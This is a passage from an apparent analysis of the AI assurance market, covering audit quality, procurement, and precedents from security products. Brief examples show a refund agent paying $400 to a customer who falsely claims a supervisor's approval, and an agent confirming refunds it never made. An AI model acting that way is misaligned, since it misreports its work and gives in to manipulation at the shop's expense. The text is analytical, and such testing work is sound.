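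A dispute in 2026 centred on this weakness. In March, the anonymous article *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the compliance start-up Delve of fabricating evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms merely approved. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that the accusations drew on leaked drafts, in which 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were allegedly almost identical. Delve denied the claims and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accounting commentator Blake Oliver took the allegations seriously but had not verified them.

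Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, since companies with similar controls may well get similar reports. The more serious allegation is that the drafts contained test results and conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence. If that is true and the auditors signed the drafts unchanged, the reports had little value as independent opinions.

Several customers, including the AI company Lovable, announced that they were moving to competitors. Sacra expects established companies such as Vanta to benefit. A seller accused of poor quality therefore did lose reputation and business, but only after a leak. Its customers may bear much of the cost. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could face liability.

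### Why the UK started with people

The UK government has to decide how buyers can tell good AI auditors from bad ones before standards for their work are settled. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT chose to certify individual professionals first, after also considering certifying particular methods, such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms.

DSIT argued that certifying methods too early could imply a consensus that does not exist and make the methods harder to update. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, it takes six months to a year on average. The shortage of standards would also make it harder to accredit firms, although the UK's accreditation service was already running a pilot for firms that certify AI management systems.

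The UK government planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that assurance work requires, and identify what information auditors need from clients. Professional certification or registration could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. A separate £11 million fund would support new assurance methods and open for applications in spring 2026.

Better training should reduce honest mistakes, and a code could extend the self-review rule to AI auditors who are not accountants. But false reports were common in Gujarat even though auditors there were already qualified and could lose their certification for filing them. Under a voluntary code, the client would still choose and pay the auditor, and nobody would have to repeat the auditor's measurements.

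## Who buys assurance tools and what procurement asks for

The tools sellers build also depend on who in the customer's organisation must approve the purchase. A programmer at the refund shop can start using an observability tool on their own, but a guardrail that refuses refunds affects several departments, and any of them can stop the sale.

### Two sales at the refund shop

Suppose a programmer notices that the agent sometimes confirms refunds it has not made. She opens a free account with an observability vendor, adds a few lines of code and sends the agent a test message. The first trace appears within an hour, and by the end of the day she has found the step where the agent skipped the refund tool. She invites two colleagues. A month later they outgrow the free allowance, and the engineering manager buys a plan at $39 per user with a company card. The legal team may still object to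 sending customers' messages to another company, but by then it would be asking engineers to give up a tool they use every day.

The guardrail sale starts with a meeting. Security wants the guardrail and has found a vendor. Legal asks whether the shop may refuse a refund on a machine's judgement, and who pays if the machine is wrong. The product team worries that honest customers will be refused refunds, and operations worries about what happens if the service fails overnight. If they all agree, engineers connect the guardrail to the order data, and the shop runs it in monitor mode for perhaps a month to see how often it is wrong. The shop then turns on blocking for a small share of traffic. The first prevented loss might come three or four months after the first meeting.

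Each extra approval lowers the chance of a sale. If four departments each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all four would agree only 41% of the time. The guardrail is also harder to sell because security would pay for it, while the savings would appear in finance's refund figures and the product team would get the complaints. Engineering both pays for the observability tool and saves time by using it.

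The difference is smaller for some products. A large observability contract also goes through a purchasing department, and a programmer can switch on a free content filter without asking anyone. AWS customers can add its refund control to their existing accounts. The slow sale therefore hurts independent guardrail vendors most, especially start-ups that could run out of money before four departments reach a decision.

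It is also unclear which department should be in charge. TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability* quotes Varun Raj, who runs AI platforms at a consulting firm, as saying "no single function fully owns it end-to-end". Platform teams often run observability, security teams get involved when there is a clear risk, and governance staff write the policy. At one Fortune 50 company, the observability team has taken charge. The analyst Torsten Volk says IT operators are mostly responsible but do not know where to begin.

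These are the impressions of a few people, but they suggest a problem that is worse for control than for recording. Any team can start recording what an agent does, but somebody needs authority over refunds before a tool can refuse one. Raj reports that forward-thinking organisations share the work, with platform teams supplying the data, security defining the signs of risk and governance setting limits on the system's behaviour. Under that arrangement, the shop would need work from all three teams before a refund cap could go live.

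### Found faults and prevented losses

A red-team vendor can make a sale with one demonstration. It attacks a copy of a shop's AI agent and shows the shop's managers a recording of the agent paying $400 to a customer who falsely claims a supervisor's approval. The managers can see the problem without statistics, and the recording would be just as striking if the attack had worked only once in 500 tries.

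A loss that did not happen is harder to show to managers. Guardrail vendors can point to a dashboard that counts blocked attacks, but that count is a poor measure of prevented harm and can rank a worse product above a better one. In the earlier example of a fraud wave, the guardrail that stopped 900 wrong refunds and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless tasks would report 10,890 blocks. That is almost six times the 1,899 reported by a guardrail that stopped the same 900 but wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless tasks.

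Counting only genuine attacks would not solve this. Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 manipulative messages, the agent alone would fall for 5% of them, and the guardrail blocks 90% regardless of how persuasive they are. The dashboard would show 900 blocked attacks, but the guardrail would have prevented only about 45 wrong refunds. It would have prevented even fewer if it mostly caught crude attempts that the agent would have refused anyway. One fraudster who reworded a request 50 times could add 50 to the count, and attacks that got through would not appear in it.

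The shop could measure prevention directly by leaving a random 10% of its tasks in monitor mode. At the usual rate of 100 wrong refunds a month, those tasks would produce about 10. If the guardrail stopped 90% of wrong refunds, the other 900,000 tasks would produce about nine instead of 90. The test would cost the shop about nine extra wrong refunds, or $3,240, which seems reasonable for finding out whether the guardrail works.

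Vendors that sell both red-teaming tools and guardrails can use a red-team demonstration to sell the guardrail. They can show an attack succeeding, switch on the guardrail and repeat the attack. This would probably be enough to make a sale, even though managers would learn only that the guardrail stops one attack the vendor chose, which is less than they need to know.

### What purchasing documents ask for

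Many companies begin a purchase by sending the supplier a security questionnaire. The supplier says whether it encrypts data, looks for vulnerabilities and has a plan for incidents, and may attach a policy or a SOC 2 report. A supplier whose guardrail has only ever run in monitor mode, which logs harmful outputs without blocking them, could truthfully answer yes when asked whether it has safeguards against such outputs.

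Buyers may also ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. An outside body awards the certificate after checking how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own work. The body does not test each product, so a certified supplier could still sell a refund control that failed half the time. Participants at a workshop described in techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) saw momentum towards certifying products as well as organisations.

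Governments publish their purchasing terms, which makes them easier to examine than private contracts. The US Office of Management and Budget instructs federal agencies in two memos, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) and *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Public bodies in Europe can copy terms from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). British departments can take questions for bidders from the UK Government's *Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* (2025).

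| | Documents | Test results | A working control to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Answers and policies | Sometimes a summary of a security test | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The certificate | No product test | No |
| OMB on acquisition | Enough to assess the system's impact | Yes, where practicable | Only if the agency includes one in its tests |
| OMB on unbiased AI | Usage policy, summary of the model, user guides | Bias tests, if the agency asks | No, though the agency can ask about filters |
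| European Commission clauses | Technical documentation, instructions and logs | Yes, against limits set in advance | A stop button, and other controls if the buyer lists them |
| UK Government questions | Yes-or-no answers with details | No | No |

OMB's acquisition memo is the stronger of the American pair. When agencies evaluate proposals, they must test the proposed systems as far as practicable. For any independent evaluation, they must use data they have defined themselves. The data should resemble real use and stay hidden from the vendor, so that the vendor cannot prepare for the test. Contracts must also let agencies check the system regularly, for example every three or six months. At the refund shop's error rate, a fault that appeared just after a quarterly check could cause 300 wrong refunds before the next check. For high-impact uses, such as deciding who receives government services,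 agencies must also have a suitable fail-safe where practicable, but they can choose its form.

The other memo concerns whether language models are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system (often called a model card), resources for users, and a way to report bad outputs, which can be just a general email inbox. They can also ask for the results of bias tests, or for details of the vendor's red-teaming and content filters. An agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, but only after the model has produced the offending output.

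The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a similar contract clause in June 2026. It would require contractors to ensure that models are "developed and monitored" in line with the same principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also covers how contractors handle government data.

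Vendors interpret these rules to suit what they sell. Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* presents the memo on unbiased AI as a reason to buy independent observability, which Fiddler sells. Dynamo AI's *AI Governance* presents the practices for high-impact uses as a reason to buy both pre-release tests and real-time guardrails, which Dynamo sells. The federal rules can support either interpretation, so an agency that wanted a guardrail could justify buying one, but few agencies would be required to.

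The European clauses go further and require the supplier to test, before delivery, whether its measures against risk work, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. The supplier must run these tests in the buyer's environment if asked. The people overseeing the system must also be able to override its output or stop it safely with a stop button or similar control. A stop button would be too slow to prevent a refund that the agent pays within a second. But if the buyer listed a refund limit among the required measures, the supplier would have to test the limit and correct it if it failed.

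These clauses are voluntary, and the supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under EU law, but the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a lighter version for other systems. The high-risk version does not specifically limit how many legitimate requests a control may refuse.

The British questions reveal much less. One asks whether the supplier's product or service uses AI and, if so, how. The government tells departments not to score the answers, although they can write and score other questions. When the minister Ian Murray was asked about independent assurance and red-teaming in public purchases of AI, he cited baseline security standards and contract terms, and said that the government was still considering how to support assurance of specific products (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial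 Intelligence*, 2026).

Some public buyers already test more than these documents require. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* describes a sandbox that Chile's digital agency built, where it checks vendors' claims before full deployment. Black Book's *"Governed AI" Emerges as the Deciding Factor in 2026 NHS Procurement* reports a survey of buyers in Britain's National Health Service, in which 59% required a formal plan for evaluating and monitoring AI that affects clinical work, and more than half said vendors' evidence was often insufficient without local checks. These buyers evidently want better evidence, but the evaluation plans they require are still a form of inspection.

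Purchasing documents therefore support the explanation that sellers offer inspection because buyers ask for it, but buyers may not be making an informed choice. techUK reports that buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement staff do not know how to interpret them. Staff who cannot interpret a model card are also unlikely to write a good test for a guardrail. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* describes buyers who have seen a demonstration, a benchmark report and a vendor's promises but have no independent way to tell whether the product works. Resaro sells testing, so it benefits from that conclusion, but participants in techUK's workshop, who included vendors and buyers, reached a similar one.

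### Buying assurance for British defence

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, found that defence and security agencies struggle to buy assurance at all. These agencies have reason to be unusually demanding buyers, since a mistake by one of their systems can cost lives.

Interviewees used "assurance" to mean anything from a narrow technical test to a whole compliance process. Many organisations had no way to decide which technique or supplier they needed. Without certification, officials could not easily tell good suppliers from bad ones, so they often adapted their own processes instead.

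Secrecy makes it harder for suppliers to help. They often cannot see the training data or learn how an agency will use a system. Agencies may also be limited to firms and staff with security clearance. Police organisations cannot describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they tend to return to the same few vetted companies.

Funding is scarce, and much of the money for autonomous systems in UK defence will not come until 2027. Purchasing is also slow. One official told Karner and colleagues that "you can't develop and buy models the same way as tanks". Suppliers hesitate to develop products when they don't know whether a project will continue past its pilot. Small firms may be unable to take on high-risk work, or work that prevents them from keeping the rights to their own tools.

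CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence introduced a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI in April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took 6.5 years to award on average. Officials still have to decide what to ask for, however. The ministry's AI directive requires staff to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS finds that this has not yet become a concrete contract term.

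Most of these obstacles would hinder a guardrail vendor as much as a tester, so they reveal less about what buyers prefer than the tools agencies built for themselves. National security organisations adopted AI before there was much of an outside assurance market, so they developed their own processes. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has published one of its tools, Bailo, which stores models with their documentation and takes them through a technical review and a policy review. Bailo is an inspection tool from an agency that does not depend on sales, which suggests that buyers favour inspection even without a push from vendors. The evidence is weak, because an intelligence agency may well keep its controls secret.

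The ministry also runs an AI Model Arena, where suppliers compete to show how their models perform in realistic missions. One official hoped that the government would set thresholds, suppliers would test against them, and the government would verify the results. The same approach could work for runtime control.

### A requirement for a working control

At the refund shop, such a requirement might read as follows:

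> The supplier will connect its control to a copy of the shop's refund system and run it in blocking mode. The shop will send 300 refund requests that break its policy and 3,000 that comply with it, none of which the supplier will have seen. The control may let through at most 8 of the 300 bad requests and refuse at most 20 of the 3,000 legitimate ones. It must decide at least 95% of requests within half a second. When the shop disconnects the control without warning, the agent must stop or continue, whichever the shop has specified. The shop may repeat the test after any change to the control or the agent.

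The requirement has to limit both kinds of error, because a control that refused everything would catch all the bad requests, and a control in monitor mode would never refuse a legitimate one. If a supplier passed, the shop could be about 95% confident that the supplier's control misses fewer than 5% of bad requests and refuses fewer than 1% of legitimate ones, provided that live requests resemble those in the test.

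The limits are stricter than 5% of 300 and 1% of 3,000 to allow for luck. If the shop accepted 15 misses, a control that really missed 5% would meet that limit more than half the time. A good supplier can also fail the stricter limits. A control that missed 2% of bad requests and wrongly refused 0.5% of legitimate ones would fail slightly more than one time in five, so the shop might allow a second attempt with new requests. A second attempt would also give poor controls another chance to pass.

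Even a 1% limit on false refusals may be too high. If a fifth of the shop's tasks involved a refund, a control that barely met the limit would refuse about 2,000 legitimate refunds a month while stopping 95 wrong ones. It would be worth using only if each false refusal cost the shop less than about $17. To show a rate below 0.1%, the control would have to allow all 3,000 legitimate requests. A simple rule that compares each refund with the value of the order might do that, but a model judging whole conversations probably would not.

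If the shop's staff took five minutes to decide the right answer to each request, preparing all 3,300 for the test would take 275 hours, or about $8,250 at $30 an hour.

A small supplier might need 12 working days to connect its control to the shop's system, 10 to adapt its rules to the shop's policy, and eight to run the test and fix any problems. With an engineer who costs $150,000 a year, those 30 days would cost about $20,000. A guardrail vendor that makes $3,000 a month in profit from each customer would need nearly seven months to earn that back from one contract. If the vendor won one bid in three, it would spend about $60,000 for each contract it won, or 20 months' profit from that customer. A two-day questionnaire would cost it less than $1,400.

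Small firms would find it much harder than a cloud provider to absorb the cost of failed bids, so the requirement might drive away the small firms that most need a way to prove their quality. Under the European clauses, a supplier generally gets no extra fee for the required work, including pre-delivery tests, unless the parties agree otherwise. The shop could instead use questionnaires to choose two finalists and pay each of them $20,000 to take the test. If the winner then stopped 95 wrong refunds a month, the shop would save $34,200 a month, before subtracting fees and the cost of false refusals, and recover the $40,000 in about five weeks.

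A shop with a tenth of the traffic would need almost a year to recover the same payment. Partnership on AI and Resaro warn that tailored evaluation is already too expensive for many smaller organisations. Small shops using the same payment software could share one test, but each would still need to check that the control worked with its own returns policy.

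## How the security industry moved between scanning and blocking

Companies have bought both inspection and blocking for their computers since the 1990s, so computer security offers some evidence about what makes buyers pay for blocking. The closest precedent is the payment card rules, which for years let merchants choose between inspection and blocking.

### The payment-card rules

Visa, Mastercard and three other card brands founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security standard that merchants must follow to accept cards. From mid-2008, under Requirement 6.6, merchants with a public website such as an online checkout had to either review its code for weaknesses or install a web application firewall. The firewall reads each request on its way to the site and can block those that look like attacks. A typical attack hides a database command in a form field to make the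 site reveal customers' card numbers.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) describes using both a review and a firewall as ideal, but accepts that this may be too expensive and complex. By then the council also allowed merchants to use automated scanning tools, and a merchant's own staff could do the review if they were separate from the team that managed the application. The council argued that a review could protect a site at least as well as a firewall if the merchant fixed the weaknesses before the site went online.

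Merchants therefore had a reason to choose whichever option was cheaper. For a shop with a simple site, that was probably an occasional scan. A merchant with old, badly written software might have preferred a firewall, because the review also meant fixing and retesting whatever the reviewers found. Imperva, which sells firewalls, advertised its cloud version to smaller businesses as an easy and affordable way to comply. Merchants that chose a firewall did not have to block anything. The council wanted firewalls to be able to "allow, block, and/or alert", depending on the merchant's rules.

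Until 31 March 2025, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) let merchants choose between a review and a firewall for their public websites. Since then, Requirement 6.4.2 has required them to put those sites behind an automated tool that "continually detects and prevents web-based attacks". The tool may either block attacks or raise an alert that somebody investigates immediately, so a merchant can still comply without any runtime control.

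Whether the new wording encourages blocking depends on how strictly assessors apply the word "immediately". If a merchant must investigate alerts at any hour, it needs the same round-the-clock cover as a guardrail vendor, which costs over $600,000 a year. If it blocks instead, it loses some sales. A merchant that takes 100,000 orders a month, makes $10 on each and wrongly blocks one in 1,000 would lose $1,000 a month, so it should turn on blocking. If its assessor lets it leave alerts until morning, relying on alerts becomes much cheaper, but a thief may have copied the database by then.

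Firewall vendors describe the rule as stricter than it is. Netnea advertises that blocking mode is "no longer optional", but the requirement it quotes still allows alerts instead of blocking. Fortra tells customers they need a tool that actively prevents attacks. Other rules may demand even less. *Report back from the OWASP Core Rule Set Community Summit*, an account of a 2023 meeting of firewall developers, reports that regulators and large companies increasingly require a firewall to be present, which doesn't mean it has to block.

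### How many firewalls block

*The State of Web Application Firewalls* (Ponemon, 2019) reports a survey of 595 people responsible for these firewalls at American organisations. Cequence Security, which sells application security software and benefits if buyers are unhappy with older firewalls, sponsored the survey. *Most Organizations Are Dissatisfied with Their Web Application Firewalls (WAFs)* (Jones, 2019), by Cequence's marketing chief, reports that 43% used their firewalls only to generate alerts.

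It is less clear how many firewalls blocked attacks. Ponemon reports that only 22% both detect and block. Data Center Knowledge's *Web Application Firewalls Aren’t Doing the Job, Survey Finds* reports that another 35% used firewalls "for detection and blocking", but separately lists the 22% that used them for both. Most likely, 43% only raised alerts, 35% only blocked, and 22% did both. If so, 57% blocked at least some attacks, and Ponemon's heading that most firewalls only detect is wrong.

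Imperva claims that more than 90% of its customers deploy its firewall in blocking mode, but gives no date or method. Its competitor Fastly claims that almost 90% of its own customers were in "full blocking mode" in March 2023. These figures could all be accurate, for several reasons:

- The vendors count only their own customers, and customers who find a firewall too unreliable to block may leave and drop out of the figure.
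- A customer can block on some sites and not others. Ponemon's respondents protected an average of 158 applications each. A company that blocked attacks on 10 of them and only watched the other 148 might still count as a blocking customer.
- New customers often start in monitor mode. Vercara (2024), another vendor, turns on its rules in alert mode first and tunes them on live traffic, so a survey of all users will include some who plan to block later.
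- Firewalls may have improved between 2019 and 2023.

The vendors' figures probably overstate how much traffic their firewalls can block, and Ponemon's are too unclear to give a reliable estimate for the whole market.

*Reaching the Tipping Point of Web Application and API Security* (Grady and DeMattia, 2021), a later survey of 500 organisations for Fastly, gives a better idea of why customers choose monitor mode. Because of false positives, 53% had moved security tools to log or monitor mode in the past year, 12% had turned tools off, and 26% had done both. Respondents reported an average of 53 alerts a day, about 24 (45%) of them false. Forty-six percent said false positives typically took applications offline for at least a few days, and the same share said this of successful attacks.

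Fastly could use both sets of figures in its marketing, one to criticise older tools and the other to promote its own. The figures are also compatible, because organisations in the 2021 survey used 11 security tools on average, and an organisation that moved a single tool to monitor mode could still be blocking with its main firewall.

Grady and DeMattia also asked 232 respondents whether they would be more likely to prefer blocking if they could dramatically reduce false positives, and 92% said yes. People readily agree to hypothetical improvements, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, the answers suggest that many buyers in monitor mode want a better control, rather than simply preferring inspection.

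Imperva and Fastly both advertise how many of their customers use blocking, which gives them a commercial reason to reduce false positives. Firewalls are also expensive for customers to run. Ponemon's respondents spent an average of $419,100 a year on firewall products and services and another $200,500 on staff, who spent 45 hours a week responding to alerts and 16 writing rules. A vendor that reduced this work could charge more.

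### From intrusion detection to intrusion prevention

An intrusion detection system reads a copy of a company's network traffic and raises an alert when it sees signs of an attack. An intrusion prevention system sits in the path of the traffic and can drop it. Network security teams usually bought both as appliances. By 2006 vendors were combining them in one product, which typically cost from just under $10,000 to $70,000, according to an article on the Information Security News mailing list.

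In June 2003 the research firm Gartner published a report criticising both intrusion detection and intrusion prevention systems. Its analyst Richard Stiennon called detection systems "a market failure" and said prevention systems had also stalled (Fisher, 2003, in *IDS*). He expected firewalls to take over the work of both. Gartner predicted that detection systems would be obsolete by 2005, according to CRN's *Intrusion-Detection Systems Earn Failing Grades*. Martin Roesch, founder of the detection company Sourcefire, replied that Gartner was recommending the removal of a layer of defence.

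Combined sales of detection and prevention products were nearly flat in the first quarter of 2003, up 1% from the previous quarter to $105 million (OODA Loop, 2003). But prevention soon recovered. Fisher (2005) reported in *IPSes are Coming of Age* that predictions that it would remain a minor product were proving false. Most vendors and analysts had made those predictions because they thought administrators would not want an appliance to block traffic. In 2005, prevention appliances seemed likely to earn more than network detection systems for the first time, according to TaoSecurity's *Sources of Free Security Market Research* (2005). By 2009 the prevention market was worth $800 million, according to InternetNews' *Intrusion Prevention Evolves as Threats Grow*.

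Fast-spreading worms probably helped move the industry toward blocking. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about 10 minutes, too quickly for anyone to respond to an alert. The damage was also easy for managers to see, because whole networks stopped working.

Gartner correctly predicted that firewalls would take over intrusion prevention, but expected it to happen much sooner than it did. Its 2019 *Market Guide for Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, by Lawson and Watts, still described firewalls as absorbing intrusion prevention at the edge of the network. NSS Labs' *A Look at NGIPS Deployment in IT Security Architectures* found that the share of very large companies with an on-premises intrusion prevention system fell from 86% in 2017 to 70% in 2019, and suggested that some had only moved to a different form of the product.

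Many customers who bought prevention systems used them cautiously. TahawulTech describes a survey of 169 security professionals that the prevention vendor TippingPoint commissioned. Among TippingPoint's customers, 91% had put the system in the path of traffic, compared with 70% of Cisco's and about 55% of Sourcefire's. Even on systems in the path of traffic, many filters only raised alerts. The ranking is weak evidence, because the sponsor came out best and only 15 respondents used Sourcefire. But two analysts who had seen the results pointed out that TippingPoint had built its appliance to sit in the path of traffic and Cisco had not, which would explain much of the difference.

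Customers often spent months learning to trust the systems. The city of Burbank, California, ran its system on a copy of its traffic for about a month before putting it in the path of live traffic, according to SC Media's *Traffic control*. A later settings change cut the parks department off from its tree-tracking application. A Gartner analyst quoted by TahawulTech said it could take a year to gain enough confidence to block traffic.

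*Not Your Fathers IPS* (2013), a SANS survey sponsored by Hewlett-Packard, reports that 80% of its 439 respondents used some automatic blocking, but only 11% used it on all their traffic. Another 28% blocked only what they could identify with great confidence. Ten years after Gartner's verdict, most users therefore combined blocking with alerts.

This is useful evidence about business models because the vendor had already sold the appliance and earned the same whether the customer used it to block or only to monitor. Vendors therefore had no obvious reason to discourage blocking, yet many customers held back. In TippingPoint's survey, they cited reliability, capacity, delay and false positives, which are much the same problems that AI guardrails have.

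The market moved in both directions. In 2014 another Gartner analyst recommended that companies spend less on prevention systems and anti-malware and more on detection and response, because tools that look for known patterns miss new targeted attacks (Rapid7, 2014). Blocking had sold well where attacks were easy to recognise, but the case for inspection grew stronger again as attackers learned to avoid the known patterns.

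### Protection inside the application

Runtime application self-protection, or RASP, puts the security control inside the application it protects. A web firewall has to infer from a request whether the application will misinterpret it. A RASP tool can examine the database command the application is about to run, so in principle RASP should make fewer mistakes. Gartner's Joseph Feiman introduced the term in 2012 and two years later urged companies to let applications protect themselves, according to Traceable's *How RASP Has Transformed App Security. What’s Next?*.

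Few companies followed that advice at first. CIO's *The unintended consequences of a RASP-focused application security strategy*, by an executive at the security company Soha Systems, says that less than 1% of web and cloud applications used RASP in about 2015. It gives no source for the figure, and Soha sold a different form of protection. It argues more convincingly that a RASP tool that stops an application during an attack itself causes an outage, and that an online retailer may not accept even 50 milliseconds of delay. Virsec's *If Organizations Are to Increase Their Focus on Application Security*, also from a competitor, adds that RASP usually has to be integrated with an application's code and produces many false positives unless specialists keep tuning it.

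Code scanning remained a standard part of software development, although runtime application self-protection (RASP) was supposed to make it less important. Scanning is much less of a burden on developers. A false alarm from a scanner wastes a few minutes of a developer's time, whereas a RASP tool that wrongly blocks an order loses the company a sale, and the developers who agreed to install the tool may get the blame. Security teams usually wanted and paid for RASP, but developers had to install and maintain it in their applications.

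The payment-card rules are a fairly good test of what held RASP back. The PCI Security Standards Council lists both web firewalls and RASP as examples of automated tools for protecting public websites, so merchants could use either against the same attacks and under the same rule. They had much more reason to choose a firewall because they could put it in front of the site without changing the code.

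Sellers' incentives explain less. After promoting RASP at Gartner, Feiman moved to Veracode, a company that sold application testing, and kept promoting it there. This suggests that selling inspection did not make Veracode reluctant to sell control. RASP also survived as a product feature. Imperva bought the RASP start-up Prevoty in 2018, and Datadog bought another, Sqreen, in 2021. Both could then sell RASP as part of a larger product, which is much easier than persuading developers to install a separate tool.

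### Endpoint protection

Endpoint protection, which runs on individual computers such as laptops and servers, is the clearest case of blocking becoming a large business. Companies usually pay a yearly fee per device, regardless of how many attacks the product stops. Antivirus programs, the earliest form, compared files with a list of known viruses and quarantined any that matched.

Antivirus software succeeded commercially for several reasons. An infected computer was an obvious problem, and exact matches with known viruses produced few false positives. Windows gave vendors a standard way to examine a file before it opened, so one product could run on millions of computers. Vendors could spread the cost of identifying a virus across all their customers. The payment-card standard has required antivirus software on commonly attacked systems since its first version, and cyber insurers now often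 ask for endpoint protection.

Attackers then learned to change their files or avoid files altogether, which made lists of known viruses less useful. CrowdStrike, founded in 2011, first sold software that recorded activity on each computer so that security teams could look for intruders. It later added blocking to the same program. The company had no difficulty selling control after starting with inspection, partly because its software was already installed where it could block attacks. Its revenue reached almost $4 billion in the year to January 2025.

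In April 2010 a McAfee update misidentified a normal Windows file as a virus, and computers around the world crashed or kept restarting. Companies kept buying endpoint protection, but the episode showed the damage a vendor could do by sending a bad update to every customer at once.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update relied on 21 pieces of input, but the software supplied only 20, and it crashed when it tried to read the missing one. The software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the crash took down the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

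CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then, less than 1% of those running Windows. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Staff often had to repair them one at a time by starting each in a restricted mode and deleting the faulty file. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, which is more than CrowdStrike's revenue that year.

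CrowdStrike had designed the update that caused the outage to gather data about possible new attack techniques, though the outage is often taken as a warning about blocking. The software did not mistake anything harmless for an attack, and a customer who had turned off blocking would have been just as exposed. The update was dangerous because the software ran where a fault could stop the computer. An AI guardrail in monitor mode has the same weakness if the agent has to wait for its answer. A tool that reads a copy of the traffic avoids this problem because the agent can carry on without it.

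CrowdStrike had also sent the update to everyone at once. Many customers already delayed new versions of its main program, but this kind of update bypassed those settings. Afterwards CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages and let customers decide when to accept them. A company can now try an update on a few unimportant computers first, though it may wait longer for protection against a new attack.

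Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 and later required those in its antivirus partner programme to test their updates and release them gradually. In July 2025 it began giving some vendors early access to a version of Windows that lets their products run outside the kernel, so a crash should affect only the product. Microsoft also built a tool that can remotely repair computers that fail to start. Running outside the kernel may make it harder for a product to detect some attacks or resist being switched off, so Microsoft has to offer vendors other ways to do both.

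Few customers gave up on blocking. CrowdStrike reported that it kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, and its total revenue rose by 29% that year. Germany's cyber-security agency and an industry association surveyed affected German companies and found that about one in ten had changed or planned to change their security supplier. Those that changed presumably bought similar software from someone else. One disastrous failure therefore did not destroy the market for a control that customers already considered essential. A young guardrail company with few customers and little money would be much less likely to survive such a failure.

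### Wiz and scanning without an agent

Wiz, founded in 2020, avoided having to install a program on each of its customers' machines. (The security industry calls such a program an "agent", which here does not mean an AI system.) A customer gives Wiz permission to read its cloud accounts. Wiz then examines copies of the customer's disks and settings for dangerous combinations, such as a server that is open to the internet, has a known flaw and holds a password to the customer database.

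This is offline inspection, since Wiz reports the problem and the customer has to fix it. Security teams paid mainly by the number of machines and other cloud resources Wiz covered. The company reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within about 18 months and $500 million by 2024. In March 2025 Google agreed to buy it for $32 billion.

How Wiz was installed seems to have mattered more than how it charged. A security team could connect a whole company's cloud accounts in a day without asking every engineering team to install something, and a mistake by Wiz could not take a server offline. Wiz therefore avoided most of the approvals that slow down guardrail sales.

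Easy installation explains only part of Wiz's growth. Orca Security had started selling the same kind of scanning a year earlier but remained much smaller. Wiz's founders had already built a cloud-security company and sold it to Microsoft, so they had unusually good access to investors and large customers.

Wiz also moved towards runtime tools once it had customers. Scanning copies of disks can miss an attack that begins and ends between two scans, and Wiz later offered an optional program that runs on customers' machines and watches for attacks as they happen. CrowdStrike similarly moved from recording to blocking. Inspection gave both companies customers to whom they could later sell more active protection. An AI observability company could also start with inspection and add active protection later.

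### What made blocking sell

The security cases suggest that four conditions help blocking products sell: a rule that requires blocking, few false positives, a standard place to install the product, and losses the buyer can see.

| | Rule | False positives | Place to install | Visible losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web firewalls | One of two options until 2025, then an automated tool | Common without tuning | In front of the website | Stolen card data | Many sold, but a large share only raised alerts |
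| Intrusion prevention | Some help from general compliance rules | Low for known attacks | In the path of network traffic | Worms that stopped networks | Overtook detection, with partial blocking |
| RASP | Accepted for card payments, but not specifically required | Disputed | Inside each application | Stolen card data | Did not displace scanning |
| Endpoint protection | Antivirus required for card payments | Low for known viruses | Standard access through Windows | Infected computers | A very large business |

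Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. The best evidence comes from comparing web firewalls with RASP, because the buyers, attacks and card rules were the same for both. The comparison suggests that having a convenient place to install a control matters a great deal for sales.

A rule can also increase sales, but it may not lead customers to block traffic. Merchants could meet both versions of the card rule with a firewall that only raised alerts. Whether they turned on blocking seems to have depended more on false positives. Users of intrusion prevention began by blocking known attacks and left less certain filters set to alert only, which makes sense when real attacks are rare.

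The table omits how sellers charged because pricing explains few of the differences. Endpoint vendors sold mainly blocking and charged by the device, while Wiz sold mainly scanning and charged by the cloud resource. In both cases, earnings did not depend on whether an attack succeeded. Pricing could still affect AI tools, whose vendors more often charge by volume, but differences in installation and false positives fit the security cases better.

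### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

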